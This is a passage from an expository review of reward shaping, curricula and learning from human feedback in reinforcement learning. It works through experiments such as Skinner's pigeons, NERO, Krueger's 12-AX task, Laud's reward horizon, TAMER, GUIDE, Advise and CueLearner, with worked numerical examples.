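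Therapists usually reduce the frequency of rewards gradually. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a 2026 proposal that applies ideas from reinforcement learning to therapy, also recommends this, but its author calls the advice a heuristic that nobody has validated against outcomes.

Thinning rewards saves the trainer work but doesn't raise the criterion, because the same performance still qualifies. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) also treats tapering praise and raising the criterion as separate strategies. Thinning can still change what a Q-learning agent does. If the trainer rewards a quarter of correct actions with +1, the estimated value of the action falls to around 0.25. The agent will mostly keep choosing it if the alternatives are worth nothing, but may switch if one is worth 0.4.

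### Training robots in NERO

In the video game *NERO*, a player can introduce both the reward and the task in stages. The player trains a team of simulated robots, then sends them into battle against another player's team (Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen, 2005, *Real-Time Neuroevolution in the NERO Video Game*). The game had over 50,000 downloads after its release in June 2005 (Stanley, Karpov and colleagues, *The NERO Video Game*).

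The player controls the reward with sliders. Each slider stands for something the program can measure, such as approaching an enemy, hitting a target or getting hit, and its setting determines how strongly the program rewards or punishes it. A robot's score, or *fitness*, is

$$\text{fitness} = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

where *w* is the setting of a slider and *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the robot is above or below average on that measure. To stage the reward, a player can first reward robots for approaching an enemy and later for hitting it. Stanley and colleagues trained a team to approach and then to fire, but learning to aim was slow and unpleasant to watch, so they gave that job to a script. They also took a team that had learned to approach enemies and trained it to avoid them.

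The player makes the task harder in stages by placing objects on the training field. In one series of exercises, the robots first attack a single gun turret, then two, and then turrets that move among walls. In another, players add walls a few at a time until the robots can get through a maze to reach an enemy. The reward for reaching the enemy could stay the same throughout, so these exercises are a curriculum.

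Even if the player leaves the sliders alone, the standard rises as the team improves, because the score compares each robot with the average. A robot that gets halfway to the enemy scores well while the others are scattering at random, but scores badly once most of the others reach the enemy.

NERO's robots evolve rather than learning from reward as Cobot and Sophie did. Each robot has a small neural network that doesn't change while the network is in play. Every 20 ticks of the game clock, the program removes a low-scoring network that has been in play for at least 500 ticks and replaces it with a combination of two high-scoring networks, usually with some random changes. The score affects which networks have offspring, but the program doesn't credit it to individual actions. In ten runs that started from random networks, it took an average of 99.7 seconds before 90% of the robots on the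 field could approach an enemy.

An evolving team can still lose an old skill. If a new exercise doesn't require the skill, networks that have it gain no advantage and may disappear. A later version of the game let players set milestones to keep a team from forgetting earlier behaviours during new training. Stanley and colleagues didn't compare staged training with training on the final task alone, so we can't tell from their results how much the staging helped.

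### Rewarding an accident

A trainer using NERO's sliders can reward only what the program measures. With a reward key, she can easily reward something she didn't mean to, because the learner may be doing several things when she presses the key.

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever they were doing. Six of the eight birds developed clear habits. One turned counter-clockwise, another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. Skinner thought each bird began to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when the food arrived, which made the next food likely to arrive during the same behaviour.

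Over many hours, one bird's habit changed from a sharp turn of the head into a hop from one foot to the other. When Skinner stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. The hopping returned when he restarted the timed feeding. He stopped the food again until the hopping died out, and when he resumed feeding, the bird began walking around the cage instead.

If the habits were accidents, different birds should develop different ones. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) re-examined the experiment, and their birds all ended up pecking the wall around the food opening shortly before the food came. They argued that the birds were responding to the expected food and that accidental reward hadn't taught them to peck. In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) gave four pigeons food every 15 seconds and found that these birds also behaved almost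 identically to one another. Most of the behaviour appeared within the first two sessions. After eating, the birds often circled away from the food hopper. They then returned to its wall, bobbed their heads, stepped from side to side and bumped the wall with their breasts. None of them showed the pecking that Staddon and Simmelhag had reported.

Timberlake and Lucas concluded that the habits probably came from pigeons' natural foraging behaviour. When they put the hopper in the floor of a large chamber, the birds circled it as if foraging on the ground. Most of the movements Skinner described also appeared among their birds as parts of the shared pattern. These results are good evidence against Skinner's explanation of the habits, but they don't show that accidental reward has no effect. Timberlake and Lucas also found that making food depend on the birds' behaviour could change the habits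 within limits.

A software agent's update rule can produce superstition even though the agent has no foraging instincts. For example, a Q-learning agent might face the same four choices at every step, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0, and always take the action with the highest value. All values start at zero, and a clock sends a reward of +1 on every fourth step. The value of whichever action the agent takes on the fourth step rises to 0.5. The agent repeats that action, and without reward its value falls to 0.25, 0.125 and 0.06, until the next reward lifts it to 0.53. The other actions stay at zero because the agent never tries them again. An agent that sometimes chose at random would find that they work just as well.

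Turning off the clock wouldn't stop the agent from repeating the action, because each missing reward halves the action's value but leaves it above zero. If a trainer punished the action with −1 just after a reward had raised its value to 0.53, the value would fall to about −0.23, and the agent would try something else on the next step.

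## Does staging the reward help an agent learn?

Staged training can be much faster than training on the whole task from the start, but it can also be slower or leave the agent with worse behaviour than it would have learned without help. To measure the effect, a researcher needs to compare the staged learner with an identical one that faces the full task and the final reward from the beginning, and to count the early stages as training time. *Sequential learning in the form of shaping* (Krueger, 2011) and *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Laud, 2004) both include comparisons with an unaided learner. A program controlled the training in both theses, so neither tests the effect of a human trainer who gets stricter while watching the agent.

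### A memory task in seven stages

*Flexible shaping* (Krueger and Dayan, 2009) describes shaping as a teacher breaking a task into components, which makes the task easier to learn. Under that definition, the teacher can change the task without changing the reward. Krueger does this in his thesis, so his experiment tests a curriculum.

In his task, called 12-AX, the learner sees a stream of digits and letters and answers L or R to each. The answer is R for an X straight after an A if the last digit was 1, and for a Y straight after a B if the last digit was 2. Every other answer is L. In the sequence 1, A, X, B, Y, 2, A, X, B, Y, only the first X and the last Y get an R. The learner therefore has to remember the last digit for a long time and the last letter for one step.

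The learner was a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a neural network with memory blocks that can hold information from earlier in a sequence. It learns by reducing the errors in its answers, so there was no reward to stage. Krueger divided the training into seven stages:

- In stages 1 to 4, the network gave one answer to everything after a 1 and the other to everything after a 2. The longest gap between digits grew from 12 symbols to 25, 40 and 60.
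- In stage 5 it answered R to anything that followed an A, and in stage 6 to anything that followed a B.
- Stage 7 was the full task.

A program moved the network to the next stage once it made no more than five errors in 30 epochs, where an epoch is about 150 symbols. Krueger trained each version 100 times from different random starting points and left out the roughly 5% of runs that got stuck. These were the average results:

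| Training | Epochs on the full task | Total, including earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| Full task from the start | 186 | 186 |
| Staged, Krueger opens new memory blocks | 39 | 113 |
| Staged, a program opens new memory blocks | 87 | 173 |
| Staged, all memory blocks open throughout | 235 | more than 235 |

In the second row, staged networks needed about 17,000 symbols in all, compared with about 28,000 for unstaged ones. To get this result, Krueger gave the network a fresh memory block for each new component of the task and switched off the blocks it had already used. He switched all the blocks back on for the final stage.

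When every block stayed open, new learning overwrote earlier learning, and staged networks took longer to learn the full task than networks that had never seen the early stages. Doubling the number of blocks reduced the staged networks' learning time only to 210 epochs, and doubling it again made learning slower. An ordinary learning algorithm may therefore gain nothing from a sensible series of stages, because it doesn't keep what it learned in the earlier ones.

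Krueger also had to know when the task changed so that he could open the next block. He then wrote a program that detected the change from a sudden rise in errors, opened a new block, and slowed learning in the old ones to a twentieth of the normal rate. With this program, the saving over unstaged training shrank from 73 epochs to 13. Much of the original advantage therefore depended on help from outside the network.

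Staging helped more when the network had to remember a digit for longer. With up to 40 pairs of symbols between digits, unstaged networks needed 715 epochs on average, while staged networks learned quickly. Staged networks also made fewer errors when Krueger trained them with short gaps and tested them with long ones.

The early stages affected how the networks answered later. In one test, Krueger left the pairs BZ and CY out of the full task during training and then checked how the networks answered them. The staged networks got BZ wrong 2.5% of the time, while the unstaged ones never did. In stage 6 the staged networks had learned to answer R to anything after a B, so these errors look like a return to that earlier response. The staged networks weren't worse overall, since they got CY wrong 3.4% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the unstaged ones.

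Krueger also reversed the roles of some symbols after the networks had learned the task. About half of the staged runs failed to learn the reversed version within 500 epochs, compared with 95% of the unstaged runs. This comparison favours the staged networks unfairly because their early training had included the components of both versions.

### The reward horizon

Krueger's network can learn from every answer it gives, but an agent that learns from reward may make dozens of moves before it gets any sign of whether the early ones were good. Laud calls this delay the *reward horizon*, the number of decisions an agent has to make before its rewards reliably indicate the best action.

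Suppose the agent is four moves from a goal that gives a reward of +1, and every other cell gives 0. After three moves it has received no reward, whichever way it went. The agent can only tell a good first move from a bad one by considering four moves together, so the reward horizon is four. If a trainer rewarded every step closer to the goal, the horizon would be one.

For the exact definition, let Q_H(s, a) be the return the agent can expect over the next H moves if it starts with action a and then acts as well as possible. Let V_H(s) be the highest such value in state s. Without the subscript, Q and V refer to the whole future. The reward horizon is the smallest H for which

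$$V_H(s) - Q_H(s,a) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{implies}\quad V(s) - Q(s,a) \le 2\varepsilon$$

in every state that some nearly optimal policy might visit. In other words, an action that is nearly the best over the next H moves is also nearly the best in the long run. (Laud also allows for a small probability that each of these statements is false.)

A long horizon slows learning because the number of states the agent can reach may grow exponentially with the number of moves. Laud proves that an algorithm designed around the horizon can learn a nearly optimal policy in time that depends on the number of states within the horizon, however large the rest of the problem is.

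How should a designer shorten the horizon? Laud's ideal is an extra reward equal to the *opportunity value* of a move, which is how much better the new state is than the old one:

$$F = \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

With γ = 0.9, a cell four moves from the goal is worth about 0.73. Its neighbours are worth 0.81 if one move closer and 0.66 if one move further away. The extra reward for a step closer is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.73, or about zero. For a step away it is 0.9 × 0.66 − 0.73, or about −0.14. The agent can now tell from a single move which direction is better. But this requires the designer to know the value of every cell, which means having already solved the task.

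Laud tested the theory on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. A Q-learning agent started in the lower left corner and had to reach the upper right one, at least 198 moves away. Each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise in a random direction. The agent received a reward of -1 for each move and about 645 for reaching the goal.

Laud varied the horizon, H, by placing accurate extra rewards on diagonal lines H moves apart across the grid, so that the agent got no useful guidance between lines. The agent took about 800,000 moves to learn a good route with a horizon of 12 and about 3.5 million with a horizon of 34, so nearly tripling the horizon more than quadrupled the training time. At the maximum horizon of 198, the agent learned hardly any faster than one with no extra reward.

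These rewards came from the true values of the cells, which a designer wouldn't normally have. In another experiment, Laud used only the rule that moving up and moving right are good. The program turned this rule into extra rewards as the agent explored, and the agent again learned a good route in about 800,000 moves. When the program favoured only one of the two directions, learning took about 3.5 million moves.

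Extra rewards can also lead an agent to take detours. Laud placed them along the left wall and the top edge of the grid, which together form one of the shortest routes to the goal. With a reward every four cells, the agent's performance got slightly worse late in training. Laud suspects the agent was going out of its way to reach the rewards on the left wall.

None of these programs raised the criterion for earning a reward. The rewards on the diagonals followed the same formula throughout, and the rewards for moving up and right changed only because the program was still working out how large they should be. The experiments are strong evidence that rewarding intermediate steps helps, but they don't test whether a trainer should later stop rewarding those steps.

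We can't settle that question with the reward horizon either, because it depends only on the task and its rewards, not on what the learner can already do. In the previous section's chain of five actions, the horizon at the start grows from four to five when the trainer moves the reward from the fourth action to the fifth. That suggests the task has become harder, but an agent that already performs the first four actions has only one more to find.

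### A simulated walker

Laud's other experiment shows what happens when the designer rewards the wrong intermediate behaviour. The agent controlled a simulated two-legged walker with rounded feet. It could rock from side to side and swing whichever leg was off the ground, and it had about a minute to walk as far as possible. The task's own reward was the length of each step, which was informative but sometimes misleading, since a very long step can leave the walker about to fall.

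Laud added a penalty for missing two targets, one for how far the walker should rock and one for how far it should swing its leg:

$$F = -\,|A_r - a_r| - |A_s - a_s|$$

Here A is a target and a is what the walker did. Laud tried small, medium and large targets, and a set copied from a walker that had already learned to walk well without extra reward.

In half of the staged-reward experiments, the targets stayed fixed. In the other half, a program adjusted the targets during the first 500 attempts, using the rule that scuffing the feet is bad. During those attempts, the walker moved at random and got no extra reward. The distances below are the levels performance reached during 10,000 attempts, averaged over ten runs.

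| Initial targets | Targets fixed | Targets adjusted first |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 m | 11.5 m |
| Medium | 7 m | 11.5 m |
| Large | 12.5 m | 13 m |
| Copied from a trained walker | 12 m | 12 m |

Without any extra reward, the walker quickly reached 6 metres and eventually levelled off at about 12. Good targets made it learn faster but didn't improve its final distance much. Small fixed targets held it to 3 metres. A trainer who rewarded small steps and never asked for larger ones could limit an agent in the same way.

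Adjusting the targets protected the walker from a bad initial choice. It also helped in a harder version of the task, which had about 30 times as many combinations of position and action and added random variation to the walker's movements. After 10,000 attempts, the walker with adjusted targets covered more than 10 metres, while the unaided one covered less than 8. Laud first had to divide the extra reward by four because it made learning unstable in early trials.

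Laud's experiments did not test a rising criterion, because the targets never changed once the extra reward had begun. They could have tested one by starting with small targets and replacing them with larger ones as the walker improved.

### Choosing the stages

Gradually increasing the difficulty isn't enough by itself. Krueger trained networks on longer and longer versions of the 12-AX task without first teaching them its components. These networks didn't get the full benefit of staging, and in particular didn't generalise as well.

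*An Empirical Comparison of Syllabuses for Curriculum Learning* (2018) provides less support for careful ordering. It compares several ways of ordering the training of LSTM networks on three sequence tasks. The order had little effect on how well the trained networks generalised, and the order that produced the fastest learning depended on the task. The best hand-made order moved from easy tasks to hard ones but kept mixing in examples from all of them, which may protect old skills much as Krueger's separate memory blocks do. An automatic method for choosing what to practise next was very competitive with the hand-made orders, so a designer may not need to work out the stages in advance.

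A designer can sometimes stage the learner's abilities instead of the task or the reward. Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained networks to process complex sentences. The networks succeeded only when he forced them to start with a severely limited memory, which restricted how much of the data they could use at first. The sentences did not need to get harder during training.

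Researchers have had little theory to guide these choices. In *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024) point out that shaping can determine whether an animal learns a task quickly, slowly or not at all. They knew of no theory that could help a researcher design the procedure, and set out to supply one. Krueger had complained of the same lack of theory thirteen years earlier.

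Without such a theory, the designer has to experiment. Krueger split the digit training into four parts because long runs of identical answers were harming learning. Laud mentions an earlier bicycle-riding project in which researchers tuned the agent's extra reward by hand until it struck the right balance between staying upright and heading for the goal. The training times that Krueger and Laud report don't include this work. A designer who spends a week finding stages that save an hour of computing hasn't saved any time overall.

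### When a person controls the stages

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a person raising the criterion while the agent learns. Krueger put people through the same stages, and this improved their average final performance on the memory task. But they were learners rather than trainers, and he told them whenever the task changed.

It would be hard to replace the program with a human trainer without changing the agent. Laud's grid agent took 800,000 moves to learn a good route even with helpful rewards. A trainer who judged one move per second, day and night, would need more than nine days. Watching 10,000 one-minute attempts by the walker would take about a week. Human trainers usually work with agents that learn from far less experience, such as Knox and Stone's Tetris player, which played well by its third game. A faster learner spends less time at each stage, so staging could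 save less time. But every reward requires some effort from a person, so even a small saving might be worthwhile.

Theory provides few guarantees for an agent whose trainer changes the reward as it learns. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of methods in which the reward may change during training, including fixed schedules and feedback from people. The guarantee that a potential-based bonus leaves the best policy unchanged assumes that the bonus formula stays the same. Bahrpeyma describes the relationship between the speed of reward changes and the learner's stability as an open problem.

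Even a guarantee that allowed for changing rewards wouldn't cover most shaping. A trainer who supplies all of the reward has no separate task reward whose best policy she needs to preserve. She also deliberately changes the best policy each time she raises the criterion.

To isolate the effect of raising the standard for reward, an experimenter could ask some trainers to raise it as the agent improves and others to apply the final standard throughout. A third group would stay lenient, to check whether early praise is enough. The experimenter would also have to compare agents that had received similar amounts of reward, because trainers who start with an easy standard will press the approval key more often, and the extra feedback alone could speed up learning.

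## How does an agent learn from a trainer's button presses?

A key press gives the agent a number, and the agent has to work out which of its actions the number refers to and what to change. Knox and Stone's TAMER does this by learning a *reward model*, which predicts the trainer's reward. Other researchers have added human reward to the task's own reward, treated each press as evidence about which action is right, or given the trainer a button that conveys more information.

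### One cycle of TAMER

In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) tried the method on Tetris, where four-block pieces fall one at a time into a grid ten columns wide. A full row disappears, and the game ends when the stack reaches the top. The agent considers every place where the current piece could land and picks one, rather than steering the piece.

To compare these places, the program describes the board with 22 numbers, such as the height of each column and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). It then works out how much each number would change if the piece landed there. The reward model multiplies each change, Δf, by a weight, w, and adds up the results:

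$$\hat H = \sum_i w_i\,\Delta f_i$$

Ĥ is the predicted human reward, and the agent chooses the placement with the highest Ĥ. The trainer watches the piece land and presses a key, which sends a human reward, h. The program then adjusts every weight in proportion to the error in its prediction:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,(h - \hat H)\,\Delta f_i$$

Suppose all the weights start at zero and α = 0.1. The first piece creates one hole and makes the tallest column two cells higher, and this example ignores everything else on the board. The model predicts 0 and the trainer sends −1, so the error is −1. The weight for holes becomes −0.1 and the weight for the tallest column becomes −0.2.

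The model now predicts −0.5 for another placement with the same effects and +0.2 for one that clears a row and lowers the tallest column by one cell. The agent will prefer the second placement, although the trainer has never rewarded one like it. With a table of separate values, like Sophie's, the agent would have learned only about the exact board where the mistake happened.

If the trainer doesn't press a key, the weights stay the same. Knox and Stone chose this rule because a silent trainer may be distracted, or may have left because she was satisfied. The agent therefore keeps its behaviour when training ends. But the trainer can't get rid of an early approximation of the desired behaviour by no longer rewarding it, as Skinner could with his pigeons. She has to punish it, or reward a better behaviour until the model ranks that higher.

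The agent can explore without making random moves. If the trainer keeps punishing an action, its predicted reward eventually falls below that of another action, and the agent tries the other one. This works less well when the trainer doesn't know about a good action.

### Allowing for reaction time

The Tetris agents placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could respond to each placement. Knox and Stone also tested TAMER on Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. The agent in this task chooses an action about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time a person reacts to one action, the agent has taken others.

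Knox and Stone divide the credit for each press among recent actions, according to how likely it is that the trainer was responding to each one. For Mountain Car they assumed that her delay was between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. Suppose she presses the key just as an action ends:

| Action took place | Share of the credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds ago | 0% |
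| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds ago | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds ago | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds ago | 37.5% |

If the car accelerated right during the two earlier actions and left during the two later ones, accelerating right gets 75% of the credit. The program averages the descriptions of the four actions, counting each in proportion to its credit, then predicts a reward for the average and adjusts the weights as before.

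This procedure treats each press as feedback on a single action. Knox and Stone accept that this will sometimes be wrong but expect the effect to be small because neighbouring actions share the credit anyway.

### Why the agent can ignore future reward

A Q-learning agent has to consider future rewards because most moves bring no immediate reward, but a human trainer can recognise a good move before its benefits appear. If she rewards a Tetris placement because it leaves room for a long piece, her reward already reflects what she expects to happen later.

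Knox and Stone treat human reward as a direct label on the action, and their agent tries to maximise only the next reward. They consider adding up future human rewards unnecessary computation because the reward model already ranks the available actions.

The argument assumes that the trainer can foresee the long-term effects of each action. She also has to give feedback on every kind of decision the task requires, so backward chaining doesn't work. Knox and Stone add that TAMER might need changes for tasks where the trainer can't see the behaviour or its results straight away.

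The trainer's feedback also has to be about what the agent has just done. If she sends a reward meant for a future action, as most of Sophie's trainers did, TAMER will credit it to the previous action, just as Q-learning did.

### Fast learning with a low ceiling

Nine people trained Tetris agents. Five knew a lot about artificial intelligence and four had no background in computer science. Each practised for two runs before the one that Knox and Stone reported. They compared the results with published scores for programs that learned from the game itself:

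| Method | Average lines in game 3 | Best average | Games needed for best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Noisy cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The best program eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines as the human-trained agents. More human training might not have closed the gap. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think the agent could get any better.

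Knox and Stone attribute this limit only partly to the trainers. Some of the highest-scoring programs used the same description of the board and a weighted sum, so an agent of this kind can play extremely well. Knox and Stone suspect that making a small, fixed-size adjustment after every press kept the weights from settling on good values. It may also be easier for a weighted sum to pick good placements than to predict how much a person would reward each one.

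Nineteen people trained agents on Mountain Car for three runs of twenty attempts each. In the second and third runs, their agents reached the goal faster on average than a reinforcement learning program tuned for the task. The advantage came from the first five attempts, after which the program did about as well. The five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than the program. The four people without a computer science background trained their agents at least as well as the other fifteen.

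### Learning from images

Someone had to choose the 22 numbers that describe a Tetris board. Deep TAMER, which Warnell and colleagues tested on the Atari game *Bowling*, replaces the weighted sum with a neural network that takes images of the game as input.

A network like this has far more than 22 weights to learn, and a person can press a key only a limited number of times. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained the image-processing part of the network in advance, on pictures from random play. They also stored every press so that the program could learn from it repeatedly.

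Deep TAMER allows for reaction time by applying a press to everything the agent did between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. Instead of averaging these actions, it uses each one as a separate training example and moves its predicted reward toward h. For a single action, the network tries to reduce

$$w\,[\hat H(s,a) - h]^2$$

where w is now the probability that the trainer was responding to that action. One press may therefore reward several actions that had nothing to do with it. The network has to rely on other presses to correct this, since an irrelevant action won't consistently come just before approval.

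After 15 minutes of feedback, the agents played better than people did, and often better than their own trainers. Other learning programs had trained for days and scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270. The 15 minutes don't include the earlier training on images, which took none of the trainer's time.

### Adding the task's own reward

TAMER ignores the task's own reward, so it wastes information when the task has a reliable one. In 2010, Knox and Stone tested eight ways for a reinforcement learning agent to use a reward model that a person had already trained. They used two models from the Mountain Car experiment, one from a typical trainer and one from the best.

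The obvious method is to add the predicted human reward to the task's reward. This worked fairly well, but a different method earned the most reward over 500 attempts. The agent learned its Q-values only from the task's reward, and the human reward model affected only its choice of action:

$$a = \arg\max_a\,[\,Q(s,a) + w\,\hat H(s,a)\,]$$

The agent picks the action with the highest sum of Q-value and weighted human reward. The weight, w, shrinks by 2% after each attempt, so it halves about every 34 attempts.

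Suppose the Q-value is −100 for accelerating left and −101 for accelerating right, while the model predicts human rewards of −0.3 and +0.5 respectively. When w = 10, adding w times the predicted human reward to each Q-value gives −103 and −96, so the agent accelerates right. When w has fallen to 1, the totals are −100.3 and −100.5, so the agent accelerates left. The trainer helps the agent find good behaviour early on, but she can't permanently override the task's reward.

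Several of the combinations performed better at the end of training than either the reinforcement learning agent or the human reward model alone. Most of them still outperformed the unaided agent when Knox and Stone gave it 1,000 attempts instead of 500. These comparisons slightly favor the combinations, because Knox and Stone tried four to six settings for most of them and reported the best. They also tested only one task.

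The agent's initial Q-values affected how well the combinations worked. Mountain Car gives a reward of −1 at every step until the car reaches the goal, so a Q-value that starts at 0 can only fall, and it falls only when the agent tries the action. If the reward model steers the agent toward good actions, their values drop below those of the bad actions it hasn't tried, and the agent's Q-values then favor the bad actions. Starting every value at about −120 avoided this problem, and almost every combination then worked better. Helpful advice can therefore interfere with learning when the initial values are set to make the agent explore.

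GUIDE (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a more recent method, adds the trainer's feedback directly to the task's reward while she watches. Instead of pressing keys, she moves her mouse within a window to show how well the agent is doing. This produces a number between −1 and 1 at every step, so she can express mild approval. Unlike a TAMER agent, a GUIDE agent adds up future human rewards, because it maximises the return from the combined reward.

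Continuous feedback also makes it simpler to allow for the trainer's reaction time. Zhang and colleagues shift all of the feedback back in time by the same fixed delay. However, a mouse left in one place keeps sending the same number, so if the trainer stops paying attention, the agent presumably keeps receiving her last feedback, whereas TAMER would receive nothing.

While the trainer works, a neural network learns to imitate her feedback, and it takes over when she leaves. Zhang and colleagues tested this method, called GUIDE, with 50 people who knew nothing about the algorithm or the tasks. Each gave 10 minutes of feedback on a game, and training continued for another 10 minutes with feedback from the network. The games were bowling, finding treasure in a maze, and chasing an opponent through a maze. GUIDE increased the success rate by up to 30% compared with reinforcement learning alone.

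Many earlier studies of real-time human feedback had fewer than ten participants, often including the designers, so this is better evidence that ordinary people can train such agents. But 30% is the best result rather than the average.

### Feedback as evidence about the right action

A programmer who turns a trainer's feedback into rewards has to choose how large those rewards should be. If the task already gives 500 points for winning, +1 for "right" may have no effect, and +1,000 may make the agent ignore the game. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem with a method called Advise, which treats each "right" or "wrong" as evidence about which action is best instead of turning it into a reward.

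Advise uses only the number of labels and a guess about how reliable they are. Let Δ be the number of times the trainer has called an action right in a given state, minus the number of times she has called it wrong. Let C be the probability that any one of her labels is correct. If exactly one action is best in each state, the probability that it is action a is proportional to

$$C^{\Delta_a}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j\neq a}\Delta_j}$$

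Dividing by a factor that is the same for every action gives a simpler version:

$$\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{\Delta_a}$$

With C = 0.8 the fraction is 4, so each time the trainer marks an action as correct, it becomes four times as likely relative to the others. Suppose an agent can go left, go right or wait. The trainer has marked going left as correct twice and going right as wrong once, and has given no feedback on waiting. Going left then scores 4² = 16, going right scores 4⁻¹ = 0.25, and waiting scores 4⁰ = 1. Dividing each score by the total of 17.25 gives probabilities of about 93% for left, 1% for right and 6% for waiting.

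The agent also learns from the task's reward, which it uses to estimate the probability that each action is best. Advise multiplies these probabilities by the ones from the trainer's labels and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the agent's own estimates were 20% for left, 60% for right and 20% for waiting, the combined probabilities would be about 90%, 4% and 6%. The trainer's influence grows with the amount of evidence she has provided, so a single label would have had less effect.

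This works well if the trainer always means the same thing by "right". But a trainer who is shaping behavior may call a clumsy action right twenty times and then want something better. She would have to call it wrong twenty times just to bring Δ back to zero.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of *Pac-Man* and *Frogger*, using a program in place of the trainer. When the program labelled every action correctly, Advise achieved 77% of the largest possible gain over an unaided agent in *Pac-Man* and 45% in *Frogger*. A version of Knox and Stone's best method, which adds feedback only when the agent chooses an action, achieved 58% and 16%. When the program labelled half of the actions and was correct 80% of the time, Advise still did better than that method in *Frogger* (22% against 9%) but did worse in *Pac-Man* (13% against 25%).

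Advise needs a reasonable estimate of C, the reliability of the trainer's labels. When the labels were 80% reliable but the agent assumed 55%, it learned hardly any faster than without a trainer, because in the formula a C of 0.55 makes each label change the odds by a factor of only 1.2. Griffith and colleagues left reaction time for later work, so their setup always matched each label to the correct action.

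### Several trainers, some of them unreliable

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extended Advise to several trainers whose reliability the agent doesn't know. The agent estimates which actions are best from all the trainers' labels and its own experience. It then checks how often each trainer agrees with those estimates, adjusts C, its estimate of that trainer's reliability, and repeats the process until the estimates stop changing.

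Even an unreliable trainer can be useful if the program knows how often she is right. In the main experiments, four simulated trainers gave correct labels 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. If the program knew these figures, a "right" from the best trainer would multiply the odds in favour of an action by 9. A "right" from the worst would multiply them by 0.43, so the program would treat her approval as evidence against the action and her disapproval as evidence for it.

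In a test on *Pac-Man*, agents that estimated the labels' reliability learned well whether 80% or only 20% of the labels were correct. Agents that always assumed 80% did slightly better than these when the assumption was right, but did badly when it was wrong.

The program also chooses which actions to ask about. After each attempt, it looks for actions whose chance of being the best is close to a random guess, such as 25% when there are four choices, and requests labels for those. Erskine and colleagues compared this with asking about random actions and with no feedback. One of their tests used a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the agent decides when to give insulin and how much. The table shows the percentage of time that each simulated patient's blood glucose was in the healthy range during training:

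| Simulated patient | No feedback | Random questions | Questions about uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| Adolescent | 45.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
| Adult | 60.6 | 80.4 | 88.6 |

Most of the improvement came from having feedback at all, and careful questions added another five to eight percentage points. These questions helped more in tasks with few good routes to success. In a game where a taxi can reach its destination in many ways, they made almost no difference.

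The labels came from a program that had already learned each task, with errors added at random. Real trainers may make the same mistakes, in which case a method that judges each trainer by her agreement with the others could trust all of them too much.

### Telling the agent which way to change

An agent with many possible actions learns very little from being told that one was wrong. If a robot can walk in any direction and the trainer disapproves of one, almost any other direction could still be right. Sophie's trainers tried to address this problem by using rewards to point at objects. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) lets the trainer say how to improve an action, for example by choosing a direction "more to the left".

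This *relative feedback* isn't a reward, because it doesn't measure how good the action was. A neural network learns to predict the correction the trainer would give. When the agent proposes an action, the network corrects it repeatedly until the changes become very small. Early in training, the agent uses these corrections in every second attempt, and it learns from the task's own reward throughout. As in Knox and Stone's best combination, the trainer influences what the agent tries without changing what counts as success.

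Schiavi and colleagues compared relative feedback with simple approval or disapproval in two simulated tasks, again using programs to supply the labels. In a billiards game, 500 to 1,000 relative labels reduced training time by about a third, and simple feedback needed five times as many labels for the same reduction. In the other task, an unaided agent failed to learn to walk a four-legged robot to a goal without hitting anything. It succeeded with 350 to 500 relative labels, or with almost ten times as many simple ones. Full demonstrations needed only 50 to 100 labels, but they require someone who knows the correct action.

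The same corrections can adjust an agent that has finished learning. When Schiavi and colleagues rotated the walking robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and 500 labels raised it to 82%. The method failed in a very different building, where the robot needed much larger corrections. Its success rate was 68% without help and 61% with large corrections allowed.

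For a final test, the researchers labelled the walking task themselves, choosing between "already optimal", "clockwise" and "counterclockwise". They gave 500 labels in less than 40 minutes. The agent learned in simulation and then guided a real robot through several obstacle courses with few collisions. An untrained person might be slower or less accurate, since the researchers knew how the agent would use each label.

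## What happens when the trainer's standards rise during training?

A trainer will praise a clumsy action early in training and punish the same action later. These responses are contradictory data for a learning program that assumes her standard never changes, as Advise does.

Knox and Stone anticipated this problem in their 2008 paper on TAMER. They called human reward a moving target and argued that a reward model should give more weight to recent feedback. TAMER's fixed-size adjustments have this effect. Suppose each key press closes a tenth of the gap between the predicted reward and the actual one, and the trainer rewards an action twenty times with +1. The predicted reward rises to 0.88. If she then punishes the action with −1, six punishments bring the prediction down to about zero, whereas a plain average of all her feedback would need twenty.

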